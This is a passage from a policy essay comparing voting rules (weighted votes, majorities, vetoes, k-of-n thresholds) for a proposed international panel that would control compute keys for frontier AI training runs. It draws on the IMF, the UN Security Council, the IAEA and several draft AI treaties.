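At the IMF, a simple majority of votes can approve loans and many other matters. Some financial decisions need 70%, such as setting the rates the IMF charges, and others need 85%, such as adjusting quotas or selling gold (IMF 2016). The United States can block any 85% decision alone because the other members together hold only 83.5% of the votes. It needs allies to block a 70% decision, which takes more than 30%.

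A key panel could copy this by giving each signature a weight and having the chips add up the weights. But a weighted vote can still give some members a veto. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) shows that the Security Council's rule is equivalent to a weighted vote. Each permanent member has seven votes, each elected member has one, and a resolution needs 39. The five permanent members and four elected ones reach 39, but if one permanent member refuses, the other fourteen members reach only 38.

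Weighted votes let a panel admit a new state without giving it a veto, and set a lower threshold for renewals than for large training runs. Each state would still control its votes as a block. Aarne and Petrie consider splitting a state's votes among several independent representatives, but they expect governments to make the representatives vote together.

The main drawback of weighted voting is that the largest holder can protect its share. Changing the formula for IMF quotas takes 85% of the votes, so the United States and Europe can each in effect block a new one, according to Boston University (2025). GlobalCapital cites reports that applying the 2010 formula again would reduce the American share by around 2.5 percentage points, to about 14%, and end the American veto. The United States could use its veto to stop that change. The quota increase that Congress was asked to approve in the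 2026 budget keeps voting shares unchanged, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*.

When one state can block a decision, the others also have to wait for its domestic politics. The IMF agreed in 2010 to give emerging economies more influence, but the US Congress took more than five years to approve the reform, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* shows that members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted the related amendment by January 2016. Without the United States, their share would have been less than 78%.

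*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites a 2002 study by Leech, who found that the 85% rule severely limits the IMF's ability to make decisions and that American voting power falls steeply as the threshold rises. A high threshold gives the United States its veto, but it also lets smaller groups block decisions, and under unanimity every member would have the same voting power. A large state that wants to pass decisions should therefore prefer a lower threshold than one that mainly wants to block them.

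Weighted voting would work badly during a war between the two largest holders. If those two together held 60% of the votes, the three neutral states could not renew anything on their own, even by simple majority.

The IMF's system has influenced at least one AI proposal. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a coalition that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI able to do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members' votes would depend on how much they invested, as they partly do at the IMF, though Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation.

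With 52% of the votes, the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any such decision, and so could any four other founders together.

If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt each finished model and give every founder part of the key, with two-thirds of the parts needed to open it. All the founders would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to seize control. If each could use its switch alone, the American majority could start a computation but any founder could stop it. This is a sensible protection against a dominant partner, but it would give the founders equal vetoes, which the project avoids elsewhere.

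### Majority votes at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has a 35-member Board of Governors with no veto. The agency's statute gives each member one vote. Most decisions need a majority of those present and voting, while the budget and a few other matters need two-thirds, so abstentions don't block a decision. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and either vote would have been enough to veto the resolution in the Security Council.

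No state on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors can block a decision alone to protect itself or an ally. But the Board has little power to make states comply. It can report a country to the Security Council, where the veto applies. In 2011 it reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor, despite Russian and Chinese opposition, and the Council took no action.

Governments probably accept majority voting at the IAEA more easily because a government that loses a vote still controls its own reactors. If the IAEA's Board held compute keys, a majority could switch off American or Chinese data centres, and neither country would be likely to join on those terms. A panel could decide inspections and findings of fact by majority vote and keep a stricter rule for the keys. That would at least stop a state suspected of cheating from blocking the investigation.

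Scher and colleagues' draft treaty on superintelligence sets up a two-member council in which each member has a veto. They write that the council emulates the "Board of Governors" of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has no such board, so they presumably mean the IAEA's, where no member has a veto.

The other draft is *Article III*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt to superintelligence. It proposes a council of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states, but without the veto. Each member has one vote, and a majority can approve a surprise inspection. If members dispute a change to technical limits, they have 24 hours to seek consensus before they vote.

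A quorum is two-thirds of the fifteen members, so the ten elected ones could meet and decide without any permanent member. This reverses the bargain made at San Francisco. The rule would prevent the United States or China from shielding itself, but it also gives both a reason to prefer the other draft.

### Fears of a frozen or self-serving panel

One fear about a veto panel is that the holders would block each other until nothing could happen. Forethought lists being "less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council" among the advantages of its coalition over a UN-led project. It accepts that a coalition would have less legitimacy and would be less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict.

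Guerreschi, in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, compares a future AI agreement with the Baruch Plan, which he says failed because no version could satisfy all five veto holders. He proposes that governments write an AI treaty in an open constituent assembly. An assembly would keep any one government from blocking the drafting, but it couldn't make a country with its own chips ratify the treaty. The lack of any way to force ratification was also a large part of the difficulty in 1946.

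Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, doubts that a single global AI agency could manage the competing priorities and values of UN members. The same differences would be a problem for a panel under any voting rule, though requiring unanimity would make the problem worse.

Another fear is that the key holders would collude. Five states with AI laboratories could approve each other's runs and refuse everyone else's. The panel's figures would still look healthy, because most requests from its members would pass. Such collusion is at least plausible, since the other permanent members did not challenge the privilege they shared with Russia when it voted on its own conduct in Crimea in 2014. A panel of five would do little to ease the concern in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), which argues for an international AI agency partly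 to keep a few companies or powerful states from deciding the technology's future.

### The case for welcoming a veto

Under the heading "Embracing Veto Power", Aarne and Petrie argue for requiring every major power's consent. They also note that some people might welcome a veto, since states could use it to demand safer development or a fairer share of the benefits.

The argument from consent assumes that nobody may impose a grave risk on others without asking them. When each state can act alone, the state most optimistic about a project decides for all. Sastry and colleagues cite Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg on this problem. Suppose a proposed run is harmful and each of five states independently has a 10% chance of mistaking it for safe. If any state can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five must agree, the chance that the run goes ahead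 is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

A 4-of-5 rule also does well, with about a 0.05% chance of approving a dangerous run. Unanimity gives more protection, but if states misjudge safe runs as often as dangerous ones, it approves only 59% of safe runs, compared with 92% under a 4-of-5 rule.

The two rules give different results only when four states sign and one refuses. The chance of that vote is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 32.8%, if the run is safe, and 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9, or 0.045%, if it is harmful. The first figure is 729 times the second. If safe and harmful runs are equally common, unanimity is better only when a harmful run would do more than 729 times as much damage as a safe run would do good. If one run in a hundred is harmful, the damage must be about 72,000 times as great.

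Someone who thinks a training run could kill everyone will readily accept even the larger figure. For a run whose worst result is an expensive cyberattack, 4-of-5 is probably the better rule. The case for a veto therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome could be, and is much stronger for a few extreme runs than for AI development in general.

The calculation also assumes that states make separate, honest judgements. If all five rely on the same faulty safety test, a fifth signature adds little protection. If a state refuses because of a dispute over fishing rights, its refusal stops the run but is no evidence that the run is dangerous.

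Respecting every major power's refusal also requires letting permission for frontier research expire when states disagree. If the old rules stay in force instead, a government that objects to what they allow can't stop it. The majority extension in Aarne and Petrie's basic design therefore gives up some consent. Confining the veto to research chips, as they suggest, would limit the damage from letting permission expire.

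Deciding whose consent counts is harder. Five governments can't speak for everyone, and some of them don't answer to their own voters. Forethought admits that its list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get some international control. A defender of the veto could similarly say that five consents are better than one. That argument supports having more oversight than a single government would provide, but not the claim that the whole world has agreed.

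### Whether the comparison misleads

Another objection is that the Security Council is the wrong comparison. Companies build frontier AI, so a key panel would mostly judge requests from firms rather than the conduct of governments. Chips would also enforce the panel's decisions, while the Council depends on states to carry out its resolutions.

The Council's record may exaggerate how political the panel's everyday work would be, because the panel would rule on requests from companies. A firm that is refused a licence can shrink the training run, add safety tests and apply again, whereas a government can rarely make an invasion acceptable by changing a few details. If the panel received hundreds of requests a year, officials might come to handle most of them as routine permits, without involving a minister.

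Companies could make the panel more political. A government whose economy depends on one AI company might sign whatever that company asks for. Aarne and Petrie think some multinationals might have enough leverage to negotiate their own votes under a k-of-n rule. A company with a key could refuse to sign for a competitor's run, and voters could not remove it. Companies already take part in these debates. Chesterman and Hall were responding to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in July 2026 called for a "simple framework" with a forum led by the United States.

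Much of the frustration with the Council comes from states ignoring its resolutions. A panel would have less of this problem because chips would enforce its decisions, so the comparison is weaker in this respect. But governments would still decide how to use the keys, so their behaviour with a veto remains relevant.

Automatic enforcement might even make key-holding states refuse more often. A permanent member can let a resolution pass because it knows that it can ignore the text later, but a key holder can't ignore rules it has signed if its own chips enforce them. The Council's record could therefore understate how often holders would refuse rules that bind themselves, even if it overstates how often they would refuse routine permits for companies.

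### Facts that would change the judgement

Critics who expect paralysis and people who would welcome a veto disagree mostly about why states would refuse. Each extra signature would add protection if states refused mainly because a run was dangerous, but it would add delay if they refused mainly to punish rivals or win concessions. A panel could test this by asking independent experts to rate the danger of each requested run before the vote. Critics would have less to fear if refusals matched the ratings, and the case for a veto would be weaker if refusals depended on relations between governments.

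Researchers also disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. Scher and colleagues report that, in the 2023 survey Aarne and Petrie used for their estimate, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad result if AI came to outperform people at every task. A panel vote cannot settle this disagreement, and experts on both sides may still be guessing when governments have to choose a rule.

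Whether the Council is a fair comparison depends largely on who controls the keys in practice. If home governments regularly refused their own companies' requests, the panel would act as a regulator, and the record of permit offices might be a better guide than the Council's. If governments always signed for their own companies and refused those of rival states, the companies' role would make little difference to the comparison.

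All three positions also assume that frontier AI will keep needing chips that the panel controls. If developers could train dangerous models without those chips, a refusal would bind only the developers who still used them. It would no longer freeze the technology or guarantee anyone's consent.
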